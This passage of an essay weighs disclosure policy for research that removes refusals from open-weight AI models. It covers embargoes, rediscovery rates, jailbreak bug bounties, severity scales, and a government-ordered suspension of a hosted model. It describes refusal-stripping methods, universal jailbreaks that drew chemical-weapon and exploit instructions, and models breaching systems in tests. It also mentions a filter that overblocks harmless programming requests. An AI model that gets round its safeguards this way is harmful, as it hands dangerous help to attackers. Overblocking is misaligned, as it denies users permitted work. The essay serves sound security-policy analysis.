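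### Sites that distribute modified copies

After somebody has made a modified copy of a model, a distribution site is the last party that can reduce its supply. Hugging Face has the powers it needs to do this. Its April 2025 policy, recorded in *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, says the site may disable access to content and suspend or close accounts. The policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas reads the policy as also allowing Hugging Face to remove models case by case, even if they fall outside the listed categories.

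Deciding which models to remove is difficult. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for any of these. In early October 2026 the site took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had openly marketed it for offensive hacking. Another modified version by the same uploader stayed up, with a form asking users to accept conditions before downloading. Other uploaders' models that were also marketed for attacks remained available, so advertised purpose alone does not seem to explain the removal. The company did not answer questions about the difference.

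A rule based on how models are advertised would be easy to evade, since an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. A rule against all modified copies would be simpler to enforce, but it would also remove models that people use for fiction or defensive security work. As a middle course, a site could focus on the few accounts that produce most of the compressed copies, which could disrupt much of the supply of models that run on ordinary computers, at least for a while.

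People can also move the files to another host. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models depicting real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The notice period was considerate towards uploaders, but it also gave everyone else time to archive the models. Removing the models without notice would have worked better, though probably not for long.

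### When a private warning helps

A researcher has a reason to privately warn anyone who can make a repair before publication that would be harder or less useful afterwards. Most of the repairs above do not meet this condition.

The clearest case is a developer about to publish weights. Before release, it can add a defence such as the decoy, repeat its tests or postpone the release. After that, the decoy loses most of its value because attackers have the undefended original. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service from 23 October, up to 12 days before the weights were due. That might have been enough time to add and test a quick defence, but far too little to filter the data and train again. A developer whose next release is half a year away can learn of the finding from the published paper and still have time to use it.

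A developer that already assumes its model's refusals will fail, as OpenAI did, gains little from learning another way to remove them. It would gain much more from evidence that its worst-case test was too optimistic, for example because knowledge it thought it had removed was only hidden. That evidence could change the developer's decision to release the weights, which it cannot reverse later.

Hosting companies deserve a warning if their customers could exploit the finding through ordinary prompts or a training service. Muhamed and colleagues cite research connecting some jailbreaks to the same internal features as refusal, so this is a real possibility. Hosts can act within days, and their fixes protect innocent customers. If an attacker needs direct access to the weights, a host that sells only text responses has nothing urgent to fix.

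The case for warning distribution sites is weaker. A site cannot take down copies that nobody has made yet, although early notice might help it recognise them when they appear. Some techniques can trace a modified model to its original, and Tse and colleagues consider them useful even though a determined uploader can defeat them. But recognising modified models has not been Hugging Face's main problem, since the ones it left up were openly labelled. A researcher would also have to avoid the site's ordinary reporting form, because it opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page.

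Some findings affect only models whose weights are already public, with no new release imminent and no hosting service exposed. Anyone warned privately about such a finding would have nothing to fix that could not wait until the paper was published.

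## What an embargo achieves without a patch

Even when there is no patch to write, a researcher might keep a finding quiet for a few months in the hope that fewer people will misuse it. The embargo then only delays publication. The value of that delay depends on whether attackers would have learned of the finding anyway and on what defenders could have done with it in the meantime.

### Who gains from publication

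*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a method for judging whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. The method leaves out the other benefits of open science, so research that fails this test may still deserve publication.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers borrowed their disclosure norms from software security without checking that the same conditions held. After OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, other teams defended publishing similar models by arguing, as software researchers do, that attackers would build their own anyway, that defenders need to study the attack, and that obscurity gives no real security. These arguments are often right about software. A patch usually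 takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates, while attackers have a constant supply of other flaws to find.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than code. They described a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and nobody can patch that habit. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

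A safeguard-disabling finding fits this argument awkwardly because the weakness is in a computer file. The argument predates the refusal finding by four years, and applying its individual factors to that finding takes some judgement, but they are still useful.

The first factor in "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it themselves, learn it from one another or read it in another group's paper. Discovering how to disable refusals is relatively easy, since anyone can download the models that were studied and measure whether they still refuse. People who only wanted a model that doesn't refuse could already get one by training an existing model further.

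Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", and disregard both the chance that another group will publish and the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. By this standard, Arditi and colleagues' main defence, that the weakness was already known, would not count. That seems too strict for a single decision, since the earlier papers would have remained public even if Arditi and colleagues had not published in 2024. But it is a fair warning to a field in which each paper makes safeguards slightly easier to disable and somebody eventually builds a tool that anyone can run.

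Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. The zone depends on what the researcher releases, because using working code takes less skill than applying an insight. After the 2024 preview, the zone probably consisted of hobbyists who were comfortable with model internals. The automated tool, which appeared about a year and a half later, extended it to people without that background. A 90-day embargo on the preview would therefore have delayed the first group noticeably but might have made little difference to the second.

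Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about possession and skill for defenders. They also ask whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether an effective one exists or the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and whether anyone can detect the attack. In the case of refusal, publication did attract researchers, who already knew that refusal was fragile but did not know the mechanism. Solutions remain partial, and nobody can detect a person running a modified copy of a model on a private computer.

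The framework's last factor is how hard it is to spread a solution. A central operator can change a website for everyone at once, but other repairs require many people to act, and they may find it costly. Hosted models are like the website. For downloaded copies the framework is, if anything, too optimistic, because it attributes slow adoption mainly to cost and inconvenience, when some owners would refuse even a free repair. Publication can therefore help to defend hosted and future models, but it can do little for copies already downloaded.

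### What happened after software flaws became public

Software vendors respond to publicity. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because they lacked its contacts and analysis, so a good private channel seems to help too.

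This is evidence for setting a deadline on any embargo, but only if the vendor can write a patch. The developer of an open-weight model can respond to publicity only by strengthening its hosted service or its next release. Anthropic easily removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, which suggests that publicity has so far put little pressure on developers to strengthen their releases.

Attackers respond to publicity too. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records of when files had arrived on 11 million real computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked which files had been circulating before the flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days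 to 30 months according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure*.

After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000. This is the best evidence that secrecy limits harm, since a few attackers had each flaw for months and many more used it once it was public. But that factor is the maximum, measured from a very low base. The study also covers only flaws that somebody was already exploiting in secret, so it cannot show how many undisclosed flaws were never exploited.

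A safeguard-disabling finding could follow a similar pattern, with a few skilled people using it quietly at first and many others using it after publication. In the closest available measurement, 10a Labs found that the number of newly modified models published per month rose almost fourfold after the automated tool appeared. That increase is much smaller, but it counts models rather than users, and any number of people can use one modified model.

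### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often independent rediscovery cuts a secret short, and they reached very different answers.

For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group, which they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. All the exploits had used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked whether each flaw had since become public. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used vendors' records of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

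| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws, 2009–2017 |
| Source | One private group | Records of four software projects |
| Rediscovered within 90 days or three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rediscovered within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% to 21.9%, leaving out OpenSSL |

Some of the gap comes from what each team measured. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that BUSBY's researchers had already found. Those researchers chose flaws that were useful for break-ins and may have found them by methods that public bug hunters seldom use. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people reported the same flaw, and many of those people were searching the same popular programs with similar tools.

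The two studies' findings are also closer than their headline figures. The 5.76% applies to a stockpile that includes flaws which had already stayed secret for years. When Ablon and Bogart followed 127 exploits from the date of discovery, a quarter of the flaws had become public within 1.51 years, or about 17% a year. The 17% rate is more relevant to an embargo, which covers a new secret. The average life in the same analysis was 6.9 years because the flaws that nobody found early tended to last a long time.

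Both datasets have weaknesses. RAND's is small and private, so outsiders cannot check it. Herr and colleagues corrected their first version after discovering that Google's automatic testing had produced some of the apparent duplicates. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The corrected rates probably still undercount duplicates, because few people report a flaw after a patch is out, criminals don't report at all, and records are incomplete. OpenSSL, for example, credits only one finder of the Heartbleed flaw, though two teams found it within days of each other.

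Neither study covered research findings about AI models. Interpretability researchers have more in common with the bug hunters than with BUSBY, since they study the same few open-weight models, share methods and compete to publish. As one would expect in such a field, Andy Zou objected that his group had already shown much of the refusal result in 2023. For a finding that builds on recent public work, a rate at or above the upper end of Herr and colleagues' range seems a reasonable guess.

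### The 2026 dispute over AI-found flaws

Both studies predate AI systems that can search code for flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Stanley asked other open-source maintainers on a public mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. He coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects and described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws.

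In the discussion, which continued for almost a month, several maintainers said they had already reached that conclusion. Jacob Bachmeyer advised treating flaws found with AI as publicly known. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, said he increasingly did so. "Embargoes now play against security", he wrote, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He doubted that a flaw found with a more powerful model was more likely to stay secret, since a determined attacker could run a small model repeatedly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel developer, said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, said the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, seemed to agree.

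In May the Linux kernel developers made it a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance should treat it as public. The kernel's *Security bugs* page says this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should still keep the reproducer, a working demonstration of the bug, out of public view and give it to maintainers if they ask. Tarreau wrote the new text, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

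Workload was part of the reason. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). People running the same tools on the same code could not see one another's reports, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates. LWN.net, a Linux news site, suggested in *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* (2026) that coordinated disclosure may become "a thing of the past".

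Other participants thought this went too far. Greg Dahlman pointed out that somebody with a small model on a home computer may find one flaw, while another may take a leading AI company tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation. He also argued that AI had sped up reporting more than repair, so dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers without producing fixes any sooner. Yves-Alexis Perez objected to Tarreau's practice of publishing fixes with few details, because the people who distribute software to users can miss the ones that matter for security.

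One company, ROI AI, disputed the claims about duplication. It had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project that Stanley helps to coordinate, and said he had not identified any of them as duplicates. It also said it would not have reported one serious flaw if it had known the project would publish the report. If other finders feel the same way, maintainers with an open policy might never receive some reports.

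Stanley compromised by advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary. He had also worried that AI services might learn embargoed details from maintainers' prompts and reveal them to other users. Colleagues reassured him that new data took about six months to reach a public model, well beyond his 90-day limit. A researcher holding a finding about a model until a release next year could not rely on that delay.

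The maintainers draw on experience rather than published counts, and the Linux kernel is among the most closely examined code in the world. Their evidence shows convincingly that some secrets now last only days, but not that all do. For findings about AI models, Dahlman's point about the resources a discovery requires seems the most useful. If a researcher found something in a week with a public model and standard methods, other people could soon find it too, with or without AI assistance. A finding that required an unreleased model or a very large amount of computation is more likely to stay secret.

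The kernel developers also tie secrecy closely to repair when they handle ordinary bugs. They will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large rollouts. That period starts when the fix is ready to release, so the rule gives no guidance on how long to wait if no fix will ever be ready.

### A worked example of delay

The calculation that follows is illustrative, and its figures are not measurements of any real finding about a model. Suppose other people rediscover a finding at a steady average rate of *r* times a year. The probability that it stays secret for a time *T*, measured in years, is then exp(−*rT*). Adding up this probability over every moment of the embargo gives the average time the finding stays secret before rediscovery or publication:

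(1 − exp(−*rT*)) / *r*

An embargo of 90 days makes *T* about 0.25.

| Rediscoveries per year (*r*) | Roughly corresponds to | Chance of lasting 90 days | Average time secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | RAND's one-year figure | 98.5% | 0.248 years (91 days) |
| 0.9 | Android flaws at three months | 80% | 0.224 years (82 days) |
| 4 | One rediscovery every three months | 37% | 0.158 years (58 days) |
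| 100 | One rediscovery every few days | almost none | 0.01 years (4 days) |

The steady rate of rediscovery is a simplification. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within the first month, evidently because some findings are easy to make. A finding that nobody else has made after the first few weeks will probably stay that way for longer than the formula implies.

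Even at four rediscoveries a year, the embargo keeps a finding secret for 58 days on average, which could be long enough to write a patch for a browser flaw. For a finding that disables safeguards, the value of those days depends on whether they shorten the time attackers can use it. The embargo delays the day attackers learn of the finding, but it may also delay the day the finding stops being useful to them.

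Suppose a developer needs one year after learning of a finding to release a model that resists it. Suppose also, very generously, that everyone then switches to the new model and the finding becomes useless. If the researcher publishes the finding immediately, attackers have one year to use it. The researcher could instead wait 90 days before publishing, with or without warning the developer at the start.

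| Researcher's choice | Attackers' time if *r* = 0.06 | Attackers' time if *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 1.00 years | 1.00 years |
| Wait 90 days and tell nobody | 1.00 years | 1.09 years |
| Wait 90 days but warn the developer at once | 0.75 years | 0.84 years |

If the researcher tells nobody and the secret holds, the developer starts and finishes work 90 days late, so the same year of misuse happens later. If attackers are likely to rediscover the finding and keep it to themselves, silence makes matters slightly worse, because they get an average head start of 34 days. Only warning the developer early shortens the period of misuse, because the developer can work while most attackers don't yet know about the finding.

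The example treats one attacker with a secret as being as dangerous as general publication, which the attack data from Bilge and Dumitras contradict. The 34 extra days would probably be much less harmful than 34 days after publication. And if the person who rediscovers the finding publishes it, the developer learns of it too and the head start disappears. The example also assumes that everyone switches, which errs in the other direction, because people who want a model without refusals will keep using the old one for as long as it is good enough.

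Because of that last group, a hardened successor helps only in part. A warning can achieve much more if it leads a developer to change a planned release. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders cannot use the finding on that model, and the benefit does not shrink with time as it does for a model that is already public.

A model can also become outdated. If a released model will attract attackers for two more years before they switch to newer ones, each day of secrecy removes a day of misuse, because the end date is fixed. At *r* = 4, a 90-day embargo would remove about 8% of the total. But this works only if the finding is specific to that model. The 2024 method worked on 13 models from the start, and a general method can remain useful after every model in the original paper is outdated, because attackers can use it on newer models that share the weakness.

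### What defenders lose by waiting

A browser vendor can usually write a patch with a few engineers who know the code, so an embargo excludes hardly anyone whose help the vendor needs. But progress on tamper-resistant refusals depends on researchers at many universities and companies, most of whom would not receive a private warning.

Even for ordinary bugs, the Linux kernel developers warn that closed discussions in a small group are less likely to produce the best possible fix. Stanley listed outside help as one advantage of making reports public immediately. Muhamed and colleagues drew on the 2024 finding for their decoy defence. They might have learned of it much later if Arditi and colleagues had warned only the developers of the 13 models.

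An embargo also keeps information from people making decisions. A developer that hasn't been told about the finding may publish weights it would otherwise have held back. A company choosing a model for its customers may trust the model's refusals more than it should. These losses are harder to count than attacks, and they grow the longer the embargo lasts.

Ninety days is an arbitrary period for a finding with no patch. A two-week wait is easy to justify if a developer has received a warning and is about to release weights. Waiting six months for a hardened successor is much harder to justify. At an average of four rediscoveries a year, the finding would have only a 14% chance of staying secret that long, and most of the people who might have worked on a defence would have lost half a year.

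## Whom to tell, and the role of bug bounties

A researcher who decides to warn a company before publishing needs somewhere to send the warning. Most large technology companies publish an address and some rules for reporting website flaws, but there is often no address for reporting a way around a model's safeguards. The few routes that exist come with conditions.

A researcher who works out how open-weight models refuse requests may notice that the same insight helps her write jailbreaks for hosted models. Companies can act on the jailbreaks if she reports them, but most reporting programmes aren't set up to receive her finding about the models' internals.

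### Which developers accept reports

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described the reporting routes at five American developers in August, and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves.

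| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | What the researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A private programme for biological risks | Payment if the jailbreak qualifies, under a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | A private programme for weapons, an open channel for hacking, and an email address for the rest | Depends on the route |
| Google DeepMind | A feedback button and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
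| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | One serious report received only an automated reply |
| Meta | No route identified | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper made the SpaceXAI report himself, emailing the company in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included the jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, but no person ever answered.

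Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tried both of Google's alternatives and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a technique.

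The companies' pages mostly support this account. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers problems such as hijacked AI agents but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security programme, though its May 2026 terms give an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the private programmes have nowhere to send a weapons-related jailbreak. But an email address alone is a limited channel. Anthropic promises in the same terms to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue, but those promises concern vulnerabilities in its systems, and it is unclear whether they extend to an emailed jailbreak.

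Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers don't reply because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents a model's risks creates a record that may later help prove negligence, so not replying is safer. This is plausible, but a small, overworked safety team would also leave emails unanswered.

These channels have two further gaps for findings about released weights. All five companies are American, while many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The programmes also favour flaws that somebody can fix. OpenAI will consider problems outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finding about released weights does not meet the second condition for copies people have already downloaded.

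### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company publishes what it wants tested, what researchers may do to its systems and roughly what it will pay. A researcher who finds a flaw sends instructions for reproducing it, often through a firm such as HackerOne that runs bounties for many companies. Staff check that nobody has already reported the flaw, grade its severity and set the payment. Repair and publication then usually follow the same process as in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

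In a bug bounty, the company pays only for tests that succeed, and it sees the result before the public does. The researcher gets money, credit and usually some legal protection. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) mentioned a wider benefit, which is that a hacker who can earn a reward has less reason to exploit the flaw. When the article appeared in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was about to test one.

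Jailbreaks still pay less than the most serious software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding in its security programme. OpenAI's reward for a universal jailbreak in biology is $50,000. The larger figure is a maximum that includes bonuses, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a skilled tester would notice the difference when deciding what to work on.

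Rules written for software can also undervalue interpretability findings. In its security programme, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. This makes sense for code, because one fix removes them all. But a finding about a model's internals may explain hundreds of jailbreaks. If a company applied the same rules to model behaviour, that finding would earn no more than a report of any one of the jailbreaks, although it would be much more useful to a developer trying to fix the cause.

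### Private programmes and secrecy agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic run their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks in private. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

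In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a defence it had not yet deployed publicly. The timing was good because the company could still change the defence before anyone depended on it. The channel for hacking jailbreaks that Anthropic opened in mid-2026 for its model Claude Fable 5 works differently.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, weapons | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
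| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in 2025 | None |
| What the researcher must keep secret | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | All jailbreaks, including resolved ones | Details, until the agreed date |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

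Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous until the company blocks it, and the instructions stay dangerous afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover harmful answers and complete prompts. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

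An embargo differs from suppression mainly because it ends. Anthropic's private terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, require participants to get consent before disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones". The company may well give consent, but if it refuses, there is no date after which the researcher can disclose the jailbreak, even if it has been fixed.

A developer may ask a researcher to stay silent until it has fixed the flaw she found. For a hosted model, that might take three weeks. But nobody will ever fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a literal reading of the agreement would bind her forever. She could avoid this by insisting that the agreement end on a calendar date, or at a specific event such as the release of the next model, with a date as a fallback in case the developer cancels that release.

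Anthropic already accepts this principle when it reports flaws to other companies, and its disclosure policy sets deadlines for them. It sets no equivalent deadline for itself when researchers report ordinary software flaws to it. In its security programme, Anthropic says it fully supports these researchers' right to publish, but asks them to disclose nothing until it has confirmed in writing that they may.

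Permanent secrecy also deters some of the people whose help the companies want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay. Users of the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology programme, and one with relevant expertise said signing was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments do not show how many skilled people stayed away, but academic interpretability researchers have more reason than most to refuse, because they build their careers on published papers.

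The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria the researcher cannot see. They like to announce that a model has withstood outside testing, so they have a motive to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. Gleave's organisation does this kind of testing and could have a role in such a system, but the conflict of interest he describes is still real.

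### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the recall of a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

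Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed that the order rested on a single report of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

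Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including one from Moonshot, which often releases its models for download.

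Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. The outcome is at least consistent with its account. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A second case that summer went differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July with White House approval, after about two weeks in which only vetted customers could use it. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research published by disclose.io, OpenAI revealed that day that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. These were broader than the one at Amazon, yet they did not stop the release. There may have been good reasons for treating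 the two models differently, but a researcher could not have predicted the government's response from the severity of her finding.

Both cases involved a hosted model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a government order three days later could have stopped official downloads but not the use of existing copies. Reports about an open-weight model, whether to a government or to the developer, are therefore most useful before release.

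### An open channel and a severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic opened its HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the channel markedly more transparent than usual. They attribute the difference between it and the weapons programme to outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no smaller. Pressure is probably part of the explanation, but the subject matters too, because defenders need to know how attackers find software flaws, while few people need a working prompt for biological weapons.

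Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results. The scale applies to prompts that help with hacking, but trying it on a finding that removes refusals from a released model is instructive.

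| Criterion | What raises the score | A finding that removes refusals from released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | High for a very capable new model, close to zero if modified copies already circulate |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort is needed | Moderate at first, high once somebody automates the method |
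| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low while it is secret, highest after publication |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is graded CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous. The same behaviour today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, another way to strip refusals from a model that already has dozens of modified copies hardly warrants an urgent report, but the first such method for a much more capable model may.

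Graders can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. They may raise it if, for example, no repair is likely soon. Anthropic's draft therefore treats a flaw as more serious if it is hard to fix, whereas OpenAI's public safety programme considers an unlisted flaw only if it has a discrete fix. Both choices make sense, since Anthropic's draft guides an emergency response and OpenAI's programme pays for repairs. But a company that had only a programme like OpenAI's would receive fewer reports of flaws that are hard to fix.

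### One weakness in many models

Arditi and colleagues' 2024 result applied to 13 models. A researcher with a similar finding today would have to contact several developers, each with its own form and terms, and perhaps many companies that host or adapt the models. The first secrecy agreement she signed might prevent her from telling the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the private bounties leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company can tell another whose model has the same weakness.

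Companies that learn of a problem at the same time may still disclose it at different times. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded this as a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, Google last. After the first company published, outsiders could partly guess what the others had not yet disclosed.

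Companies also disagree about whether there is anything to fix. In 2026 the security firm Wiz reported the same weakness in six AI coding assistants. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, two smaller companies were still working on theirs, and Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, although it had already added a related warning. A finding about refusals would invite the same dispute, because a developer could reasonably say that it never promised its safeguards would survive somebody altering the weights.

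Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a way to settle such arguments. They noted that the software definition of a vulnerability leaves out many problems with AI models, and that developers expect a model to make some mistakes. One missed message is not a flaw in a spam filter, for example, but an easy way to get any message past it would be worth reporting. They therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer has set for the model.

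Under their scheme, the developer would state that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. An automated process would help check whether a reported problem is real, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The scope could expand to cover common uses the developer had not foreseen. Two of the three authors worked at Hugging Face.

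For open-weight models, the most useful part of a bug bounty might be its written scope. A developer would have to say whether its refusals are meant to withstand changes to the model, and customers could read the answer. Some developers would presumably say no and so put the problem out of scope, but that would be more candid than letting people assume the refusals are durable.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added proposals for standard report forms, legal protection for testers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would work similarly. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, to an independent body. Specialists would grade it, and the body would notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Participating developers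 would pay for the bounties, and the public would get statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found and how long repairs took.

Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to respond. They do not discuss an advantage it has over the private bounties, which is that CERT/CC's 45-day limit would presumably give each report an end date from the start.

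CERT/CC would still have to decide whom to notify. As with its note on classifiers, it would have no complete list, because anyone can adapt an open-weight model and deploy it without telling the original developer. A coordinator could reasonably start with the developers and large hosts that can still fix their systems, and let the rest learn from the public report.

### A bounty on released weights

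OpenAI has run one large bounty on a model whose weights were already public. On 5 August 2025, it released two gpt-oss models and opened a contest to find problems in the smaller one, which could run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The prize fund was $500,000. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that contestants had to find vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before.

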